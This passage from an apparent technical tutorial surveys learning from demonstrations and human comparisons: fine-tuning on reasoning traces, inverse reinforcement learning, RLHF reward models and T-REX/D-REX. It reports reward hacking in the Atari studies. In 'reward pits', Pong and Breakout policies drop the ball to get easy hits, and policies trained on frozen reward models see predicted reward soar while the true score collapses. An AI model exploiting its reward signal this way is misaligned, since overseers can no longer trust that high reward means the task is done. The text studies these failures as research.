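A further test separates correctness from fit to the learner. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct ones, varying the proportions. They recorded Gemma-2-2B's loss on each set at the start of training. A lower starting loss means the traces are closer to what the learner would have written.

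| Traces used for training | Best score on MATH | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Right answers with 25% flawed traces | 18% | 0.55 |
| Right answers with 50% flawed traces | 14% | 0.59 |
| Right answers with 75% flawed traces | 12% | 0.58 |
| Flawed traces only | 8% | 0.59 |

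All six model-written sets fit the learner about equally well, but the scores ranged from 8% to 23%, so correctness matters a great deal among traces with similar fit. Fit helps explain only why the human solutions did worse than three of the model-written sets, including the one in which every answer was wrong. Correctness mattered even more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The three learners scored 34% to 38% after training on traces with right answers and 16% to 21% after training on traces with wrong ones.

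To test fit directly, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model reword the human solutions without adding detail. The score on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which had reached 34% with correct model-written traces. This is good evidence that wording matters when the mathematics stays the same. It is weaker evidence that the rewording helped by bringing the solutions closer to the learner, because it lowered perplexity (how unexpected the text is to the model) by only about 3%. The reworded solutions may have been easier to learn from for another reason, such as a more regular layout.

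### Ten examples

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to ten examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, on these examples for twenty passes. The traces came from a version of the same model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

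| The ten examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 37.8 |
| Full solutions with correct answers | 64.0 |
| Full solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4 |
| Solutions containing garbled text | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Correct answers with no steps | 8.3 |

Ten problems can't teach a model enough mathematics to gain 26 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned to write out solutions step by step, a format that let it use skills it already had. The last row supports this conclusion. Training on correct answers without steps taught the model to skip its working, and its score collapsed. Five new draws of ten examples gave almost the same results, so the results didn't depend on a lucky selection.

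The corrupted examples did not help on every test. Mismatched solutions lowered the score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 54.2 to 48.4, and shuffled steps made almost no difference on college mathematics. The effect also depends on the model being trained. Yang and colleagues found that weaker models failed to generalise from the formatted examples and stronger ones gained less.

Wrong answers lowered this model's score by 1.5 points, whereas a full training set of flawed reasoning lowered Gemma-2-2B's from 23% to 8%. The models and the kinds of error differ, but the size of the set is probably an important reason for the gap. A handful of examples can change how a model lays out its work without changing much else, while thousands of flawed ones also teach it to reason badly. Developers can therefore worry mainly about form when the set is very small, but they need to check the content of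 a large one as well.

In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report other cases in which small sets were enough. The 2025 papers *LIMO* and *s1*, for example, used about a thousand or fewer carefully chosen examples, favouring hard and varied problems. The survey also cites work in which more data made the results worse. But it warns that weak models may fail to learn long traces, so success with a thousand examples reflects the pretrained model as much as the examples.

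### Stronger teachers and longer traces

If fit matters, a weaker model may be a better teacher than the best one available. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison in which models learned better from traces that moved towards an answer by direct deduction than from traces that branched into many alternatives, even when the branching traces came from a stronger model. Small models learn better when some of the traces are short, when the traces come from a smaller teacher, or when a medium-sized model first learns from the large one and then writes the examples.

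Copying another model can even make the learner worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, reports that training on a different model's outputs often lowers ability substantially. Its tentative explanation is that the learner has to reason in an unfamiliar style and does it badly. A little further training on unrelated data, enough to bring back the original style, restored most of the lost ability. That is hard to explain if the first round of training had erased the skills.

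A correct human solution that is a poor target for imitation can still be useful as a hint. When the model fails a problem in every attempt, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reveals part of the reference solution, and a little more after each further round of failures. The model then uses the hint to write its own complete solution. If this scores higher than all its unaided attempts, the model trains on it as a response to the original problem, without the hint, and so learns from the human's idea in wording it can reproduce.

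Length is an unreliable sign of quality, and the studies surveyed by Yu and colleagues have conflicting results about it. Several find that models learn better from longer traces, and one finds that length matters more than the difficulty of the problem. Another finds that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls, with the peak at a longer length for harder tasks and a shorter length for more capable models. Since the studies used different tasks and learners, their results may fall on different parts of the same curve.

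*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found a similar pattern in the reasoning that finished models produce. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy rose with the length of an attempt up to a point and then fell, and correct attempts were shorter on average than incorrect ones. An attempt may be long because the model was already stuck, so this result doesn't mean that developers should shorten long traces. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that models trained on a reasoning model's outputs copied its wordiness but not the way it matched its effort to the difficulty of the problem.

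The shortest correct solution has the same defect as a recording of perfect driving, because neither shows how to recover from a mistake. Yu and colleagues cite work in which models trained only on ideal shortest paths did not learn to backtrack, while models trained by RL did. Other work in their survey found that removing repetitive steps helped, but that keeping some mistaken steps may teach a model to check and correct its work. Presumably this works only if a later step in the trace identifies the mistake. A filter that looks for wrong steps would treat such a trace the same as one in which the mistake goes unnoticed.

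A developer choosing among several sources of traces can start by measuring the learner's loss on a sample from each. This takes very little compute and shows which sources are far from the learner's own way of writing. Someone also has to read a sample of the steps, because the loss can't be used to detect false mathematics: the flawed traces had a starting loss of 0.59. The most direct test is to train a separate copy of the learner on a few hundred traces from each source and score its complete answers to new problems. These scores should be compared with a baseline, the untrained model's score when its prompt includes a few worked examples. Without that baseline, the human solutions in the MATH experiment would have looked like a modest success.

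## Inferring the expert's goal from demonstrations

Even excellent demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators met. Suppose a developer records a driver's commute for a few weeks, and then the city closes a bridge. A policy trained by imitation has no examples of the detour. If the developer had instead inferred that the driver wants to arrive quickly and dislikes tolls, a route planner could combine those preferences with a map to find a good detour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give transfer to new environments as one reason to learn a reward instead of copying a policy. Their other reasons are that a system may have to outperform the person, and that people may want to inspect its goal.

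In Ng and Russell's version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner is given the possible situations and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each next situation, and the expert's policy. It has to find a reward under which that policy is optimal.

### Why there is no unique answer

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the total reward the expert can expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If the reward depends only on the situation, the expert's policy $\pi$ is optimal when, for every situation $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

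$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

The condition means that no change of action leads to a better expected future. If the reward is zero everywhere, every $V^\pi(s')$ is zero, so both sides are zero and the condition holds. The same is true for any other policy, so all behaviour is optimal under this reward. The zero reward therefore fits every driver but gives the route planner no basis for choosing between routes.

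*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, so the learner needs another rule to choose among them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the earliest methods looked for the reward under which the expert beats other policies by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. But the method's designer chose to prefer a wide margin, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports that choice.

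### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to find the right reward. In their approach, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer lists in advance, such as minutes spent and pounds paid. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the average feature totals under a policy, $\mu_E$ the expert's averages, and $w$ the unknown weights. The difference in expected reward between the policy and the expert is then at most

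$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|$$

A policy with the same averages as the expert earns the same reward whatever the weights are. To find one, the learner picks the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of all the policies found so far, trains a new policy on those weights by RL, and repeats until no weights leave the expert clearly ahead. Abbeel and Ng showed that this takes few rounds and produces a policy that performs close to the expert on the expert's own reward, even though the method may never recover that reward.

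This is a good guarantee for imitation, but it holds only on the roads where the expert drove. After the bridge closes, the choice of detour depends on the weights, and the method may have found the wrong ones.

Different behaviours can also produce the same averages. If three roads take 20, 25 and 30 minutes and the driver averages 23, the driver might take the fastest road 70% of the time and the slowest 30%, or the fastest 40% and the middle one 60%.

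### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits, the one with the highest entropy. It adds no preference beyond what the averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

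A trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, with each extra unit making it about 2.7 times as likely. For the three roads, the formula gives probabilities of 55%, 29% and 15%, so every five minutes saved makes a road 1.9 times as likely. To fit the weights, the learner adjusts them until the average features the formula predicts match the expert's.

An example with two routes shows what the method can and can't recover. The motorway takes 20 minutes and costs £3, and the back road takes 30 minutes and is free. Over ten days, a driver takes the motorway seven times. For the formula to match these choices, the motorway's reward must exceed the back road's by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If each minute lowers the driver's reward by $a$ and each pound lowers it by $b$, then $10a - 3b = 0.85$, which is one equation with two unknowns. Here are two of its solutions.

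| | Driver who ignores money | Driver who values an hour at £25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minute, $a$ | 0.085 | 0.30 |
| Cost of a pound, $b$ | 0 | 0.72 |
| Predicted motorway share at a £3 toll | 70% | 70% |
| Predicted motorway share at a £6 toll | 70% | 21% |

Both solutions fit the ten days exactly, but they give different predictions if the toll changes. A few records from days with a different toll would show which is closer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a learner can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments, but their objection concerns people who don't act optimally.

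### Adversarial imitation

Many IRL methods are slow because every candidate reward needs its own round of RL. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) instead learns a policy directly by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's situation-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy learns by RL to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The policy trains on its own attempts, so it gets feedback even after it has left the expert's path, which plain imitation doesn't provide. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator gives every pair a probability of 0.5, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It then no longer separates good actions from bad ones, so the developer has a policy but no reusable goal.

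### The noisily rational expert

People make mistakes, so most current methods assume that the expert is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on. The assumption is that

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always chooses the best action. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Maximum entropy makes the same assumption about whole trajectories.

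The assumption fails for the noughts-and-crosses players, because noise can explain an occasional mistake but not one that most players make. If they want to avoid losing, a corner is worth −1 and a side square 0, so the formula puts the share of corners at $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is never above 50%. Seven in ten players took the corner, so the learner still has to conclude that they like losing, just as it did when it assumed perfect play.

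Such mistakes are common outside games too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't solve this problem by inferring the person's mistakes together with their goal from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The noughts-and-crosses players could want a draw and misjudge corners, or want to lose and play well, or want nothing and take corners out of habit.

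Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that it favours the wrong answers. Every pair that fits must generate the person's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

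- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes
- a planner that takes whatever pays least at once, with the same reward made negative.

If a planner and a reward together give a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, reversing the signs of both also explains it, with a program of nearly the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from what they want to avoid.

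Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail. Even without this conjecture, a preference for simplicity wouldn't reliably pick the original pair over the reversed one. More data wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes the learner knows the policy perfectly.

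### Small errors in the model of the person

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether the inferred reward is almost right when the developer assumes a planner, such as noisy rationality, that is almost right. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

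An error in $\beta$ does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. An error in $\gamma$ can be serious, however small it is, because the learner can't rule out a reward more than 0.5 away from the true one, a distance that Skalse and Abate call very large. The same is true of errors in the assumed effects of actions.

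The reason is an ambiguity in the reward that is normally harmless. For any function $\Phi$ of the situation, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, leaves behaviour unchanged. The additions cancel along a trajectory except for a constant that depends on where it starts, so the learner can't detect them. But they cancel only if $\gamma$ matches the person's true discount factor. If the learner assumes 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, each step keeps a leftover of $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$. Where $\Phi$ is 1,000, that is a false penalty of 10, which could swamp the real rewards.

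Small errors in the observed policy can be as damaging. Under noisy rationality, we infer that a driver who takes the motorway on 51 days in 100 prefers it, and that one who takes it on 49 prefers the back road, so misrecording two days can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed policy is even slightly wrong, no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee that the inferred reward is reasonably accurate. Noisy rationality is one such model.

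These worst-case results don't show how often real data leads to a bad reward. The discounting example needs a very large $\Phi$, which a developer could exclude by allowing only rewards built from a few plausible features. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but point out that the allowed rewards must still include the true one. They also note that a wrong reward matters less when the aim is only to imitate the expert. It matters most for transfer, which was the reason for inferring a reward.

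### Assumptions and other evidence

Developers can still infer goals. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A developer can state a few such assumptions explicitly, for example that commuters care about time and money and that neither weight is negative. These assumptions are limited enough to test by fitting the weights to the driver's choices at one toll and checking whether they predict the driver's choices at another. It also helps if people can read the reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use a language model to search for a reward written as program code, which a developer can inspect for anything the expert plainly doesn't want.

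The alternative, which Skalse and Abate also recommend, is to collect a second kind of evidence. Once the noughts-and-crosses players say they prefer a draw to a loss, the learner can tell that the corner was a mistake. Rewards fitted to comparisons depend on such answers and on the assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer.

### Rewards from expert reasoning

Two recent projects apply adversarial IRL to language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic on expert reasoning traces. Its good examples are the expert's traces and any model traces that reach the expert's answer. Its bad examples are the model's other traces and expert traces with errors added. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the expert's answers without the reasoning.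 Its critic receives an expert answer and a model answer side by side, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward when the critic picks wrongly or declares a tie.

| Test | SFT | RL on the inferred reward | RL with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7 billion parameters (Fanconi and colleagues) | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
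| DeepMath, 7 billion (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion (Cai and colleagues) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The mathematics results are weak evidence that either critic inferred a goal, even though the gains over SFT look large. When Fanconi and colleagues stopped using agreement with the expert's answer to sort the examples, a smaller model's GSM8K score fell from 56% to 31%, because the critic learned to recognise the expert's style. On GSM8K the expert's answer is the correct one, so sorting by it amounts to using an answer key. Cai and colleagues also give their critic the expert's answer during training. Their SFT baseline is weak as well, since it learns to give answers without showing any working, and on DeepMath it scored below the untrained model's 44.2%. Adding reasoning written by the model itself raised the SFT score to 48.6%.

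Poetry is a better test because it has no answer key. However, another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, and the expert's poem still won most of the time.

Fanconi and colleagues' results were also uneven. With one score at the end of each trace, their method beat SFT in seven of nine model-dataset combinations. The three gains on GSM8K were large, but the other four were 0.4 to 1.7 points, within the margin of error. When the critic scored every token, the GSM8K result in the table dropped from 85.8% to 38.4%.

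They also tested whether a learned reward carries over to new material. They took critics trained on arithmetic, medical or general science questions and had them choose the best of 16 answers from a different model. All 18 combinations beat a random pick, by 1.9 to 13 points, including 12 in which the critic was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. But choosing among finished answers is easier than serving as the reward in RL, because RL keeps moving the policy toward whatever the critic scores highly. In some of their training runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

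## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A developer who wants to train on judgements such as "the drawn game is better than the lost one" needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

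$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the noisy rationality model again, applied to a choice between two clips instead of a choice among actions. Chess ratings use the same curve, and a one-unit difference in reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

The reward model trains by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the answers:

$$L = -\sum \big[\,\mu \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-\mu)\log P(2 \succ 1)\,\big]$$

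Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip, so the loss is 0.31 if they choose it and 1.31 if they choose the second. Training then widens the gap between the totals by a step proportional to 0.27 if they chose the first clip, or narrows it by a step proportional to 0.73 if they chose the second. The model therefore changes more in response to answers it gave a low probability.

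As a result, a careless click on an obvious pair produces a large loss. If the totals differ by 10, the wrong answer has a loss of 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the pair. The prediction becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, so no single answer can have a loss above 3.

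Adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change the prediction, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. This is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but if an attempt can end early, adding a constant to every step changes what the policy learns. For example, if an attempt ends when a robot falls, adding 0.1 per step encourages the robot to stay upright, while subtracting 0.1 encourages it to fall immediately. Comparisons can determine the constant if one of the two clips ends early. In a delivery task, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used 72 such pairs out of 500.

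A comparison also doesn't show which step led to the preference, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a person prefers the clip in which a robot jumps and lands well, the higher total reward could come from the jump or the landing. Separating the two requires other clips that contain only one of them, or more information from the judge. That paper's method asks judges for their reasons as well as their preferences.

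### Asking while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues started with a policy that acted at random and ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy learned by RL to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. In the third, the reward model trained on these comparisons and passed its updated predictions back to the policy.

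The judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, so a full experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of what the policy did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the results of ordinary RL on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a walking robot, where they were more useful. People did better on Ant because the instructions told them to prefer an upright robot, which was a helpful intermediate goal.

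Seven Atari games were harder. Policies trained with 5,500 human comparisons improved on most of them but often did worse than ordinary RL. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat the ordinary RL program it was compared with. Enduro awards points for passing cars, which random driving rarely achieves, but the judges also rewarded progress towards passing one. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences between results from human and simulated answers could be due to chance.

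These tests all had a true reward to compare against, but the method is more useful when there is none. For this task, the researchers judged 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. From these, Hopper, the one-legged robot, learned to do one backflip after another and land upright, without anyone having to work out a formula for a good backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also tested a version that collected all its comparisons at the start. It did poorly because the reward model was trained only on early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

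### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Comparisons can't help a policy that starts at random until it does something worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations to get past this stage. For each of nine games, an expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play.

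1. The policy learns to imitate the tester.
2. The copy plays, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip is 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trains on the answers.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached to them.
5. The policy plays 100,000 steps and improves by RL on the predicted reward.
6. The judge compares new pairs from this play, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of answers.
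7. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until there have been 500 rounds, with fewer questions in later rounds.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A simulated judge with access to the game's score answered most of the questions, which made it possible to run each setting three times. In some runs, the system created extra training pairs automatically by labelling a clip of the tester as better than a clip of the first copy.

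The table gives approximate scores from runs with a simulated judge and the full schedule. The column for both kinds of data includes the automatic pairs, and the last column shows a similar program trained on the demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
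| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through a long series of rooms and traps before the score changes much. A judge comparing two clips of aimless play can only declare a tie, because neither is better. In Q\*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, and even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, gave a significant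 improvement.

Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract and discussion that the combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but in their results section they report that it did so in all except Private Eye, which makes eight. Seven is the safer figure to quote.

They also describe play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. If that means better than the tester, the standard was low, because the tester lost at Pong by eight points on average and was relatively poor at Enduro. In Q\*bert and Seaquest, where the tester was strong, the trained policies scored less than a sixth as much. The results are good evidence that comparisons can improve a policy that imitates its demonstrator poorly, but they don't show that the method can match a strong player.

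Comparisons also convey little about the size of a difference in reward. Someone choosing between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as someone choosing between 10 and 100, and the model can learn the difference only from other pairs that involve rewards in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface for air, partly because the comparisons did not convey how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

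### What went wrong in the Atari study

In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because training kept an imitation term throughout RL. This term pushed the policy to rate the tester's actions above all others, even once the policy could drive better than the tester. Phasing it out improved scores in Enduro but lowered them in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy still needed the demonstrations. In Breakout, the automatic pairs hurt performance because they taught the reward model to prefer the tester's play. The tester never used the best way to score, which is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks through a tunnel.

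Human judges replaced the simulated one in some runs. Scores were similar in most games and higher in Beamrider, but clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The judges got 5% to 10% of pairs wrong, which explains part of the drop. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated judge a similar error rate, scores hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. So few pairs in that game differ in score that a small number of wrong answers can presumably outweigh the right ones.

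The judges also tried to help by rewarding behaviour that seemed likely to lead to success. In Montezuma's Revenge, they preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy could keep collecting predicted reward by repeating the same fruitless behaviour. The judges also penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

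Rewarding intermediate steps had worked for Christiano and colleagues in Ant and Enduro, because a robot that stays upright is in a good position to walk and a driver who keeps gaining on a car will eventually pass it. But a policy can hit a ball or head in a promising direction forever without getting any closer to winning. Before telling judges to reward an intermediate step, a developer should therefore ask what would happen if the policy did only that.

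The most serious failure occurred when the reward model stopped learning from new comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed, because the policies exploited the reward model by finding behaviour it overrated. When comparisons continue, a judge sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs with continued comparisons, especially when the answers were noisy, but lasting exploitation occurred only with frozen models.

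Most of this evidence comes from a simulated judge that compares behavior using the true score, so exploits don't distort its judgments. A person has to notice an exploit before marking it down.

### Learning from ranked failures

Comparisons can also rank the demonstrations themselves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed T-REX, which learns a reward from what separates poor attempts from slightly better ones, then trains a policy to improve further by the same measure. The ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would fit any single expert, because that reward can't place one attempt above another.

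T-REX needs only a few ranked games. Twelve games give 66 pairs, which the method cuts into about 6,000 pairs of short stretches. Some labels are wrong because each stretch inherits the rank of its game, and a good game can contain a bad stretch. In each pair, the stretch from the better game never starts earlier than the one from the worse game, so the model doesn't learn to reward the start of a game more than its later stages. After fitting the reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, T-REX runs ordinary RL without collecting more comparisons.

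A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), removed the human ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator. It then has the policy play games with different levels of randomness in its actions, and ranks games played with less randomness higher. The Atari experiments used five levels of randomness, with 20 games at each level. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking.

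| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

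T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two simulated robot tasks that are not in the table. These results use the best of three runs, as measured by the true score. A developer without a true score couldn't pick the best run this way. The demonstrations came from partly trained RL programs, so they left a lot of room for improvement.

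The huge Q\*bert scores are weak evidence about the quality of the learned rewards. The T-REX policy found a repeatable trick in which an enemy jumps off the edge, although its reward model predicted true scores poorly in that game. The D-REX policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The other gains are more convincing. In every game except Pong, D-REX beat a policy rewarded with one point for each step it stayed alive, so its learned rewards contained more than a preference for survival.

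Trained on demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. Like Hero, both games require navigating a maze while balancing several aims. Twelve poor demonstrations may not show which aim matters most.

### The condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition under which the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is certain to do better than the demonstrations. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Write $J(\pi^*)$ for the true total reward of the best possible policy and $J(D)$ for the average of the demonstrations. The guarantee holds if

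$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's room for improvement. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the feature totals of $\hat\pi$ and those of the best policy. If the largest reward error is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the last term is 2, so a demonstrator whose room for improvement is 3 satisfies the inequality as long as $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 1.

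Weak demonstrators make the left side larger, but their attempts include fewer of the situations that a good policy will reach, and the error there may be large. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, T-REX learned from nine attempts that covered at most 12.5 units of distance. Its policy covered 46.9, while RL on the true reward covered 199. With better attempts at Ant, covering up to 54.6, T-REX's policy covered only 7.3 because the learned reward followed the true one less closely.

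The ranking also has to be mostly right. In tests on Hopper, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari games, the majority answer agreed with the true score for between 59% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, including Beam Rider, where the majority was right on only 63% of pairs. In Enduro, where the majority was right on 59%, T-REX scored almost nothing.

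D-REX also assumes that random actions make the copy worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum confirmed this for their tasks, but it fails for the noughts-and-crosses players. Their copy takes a losing corner 70% of the time. Two of the six free squares are corners, so a random move takes one only 33% of the time. Random moves therefore raise the average reward from −0.7 to −0.33, but D-REX ranks the random games lower and learns to prefer corners. If a person ranked the same ten games by result, T-REX would learn that the corners lose.

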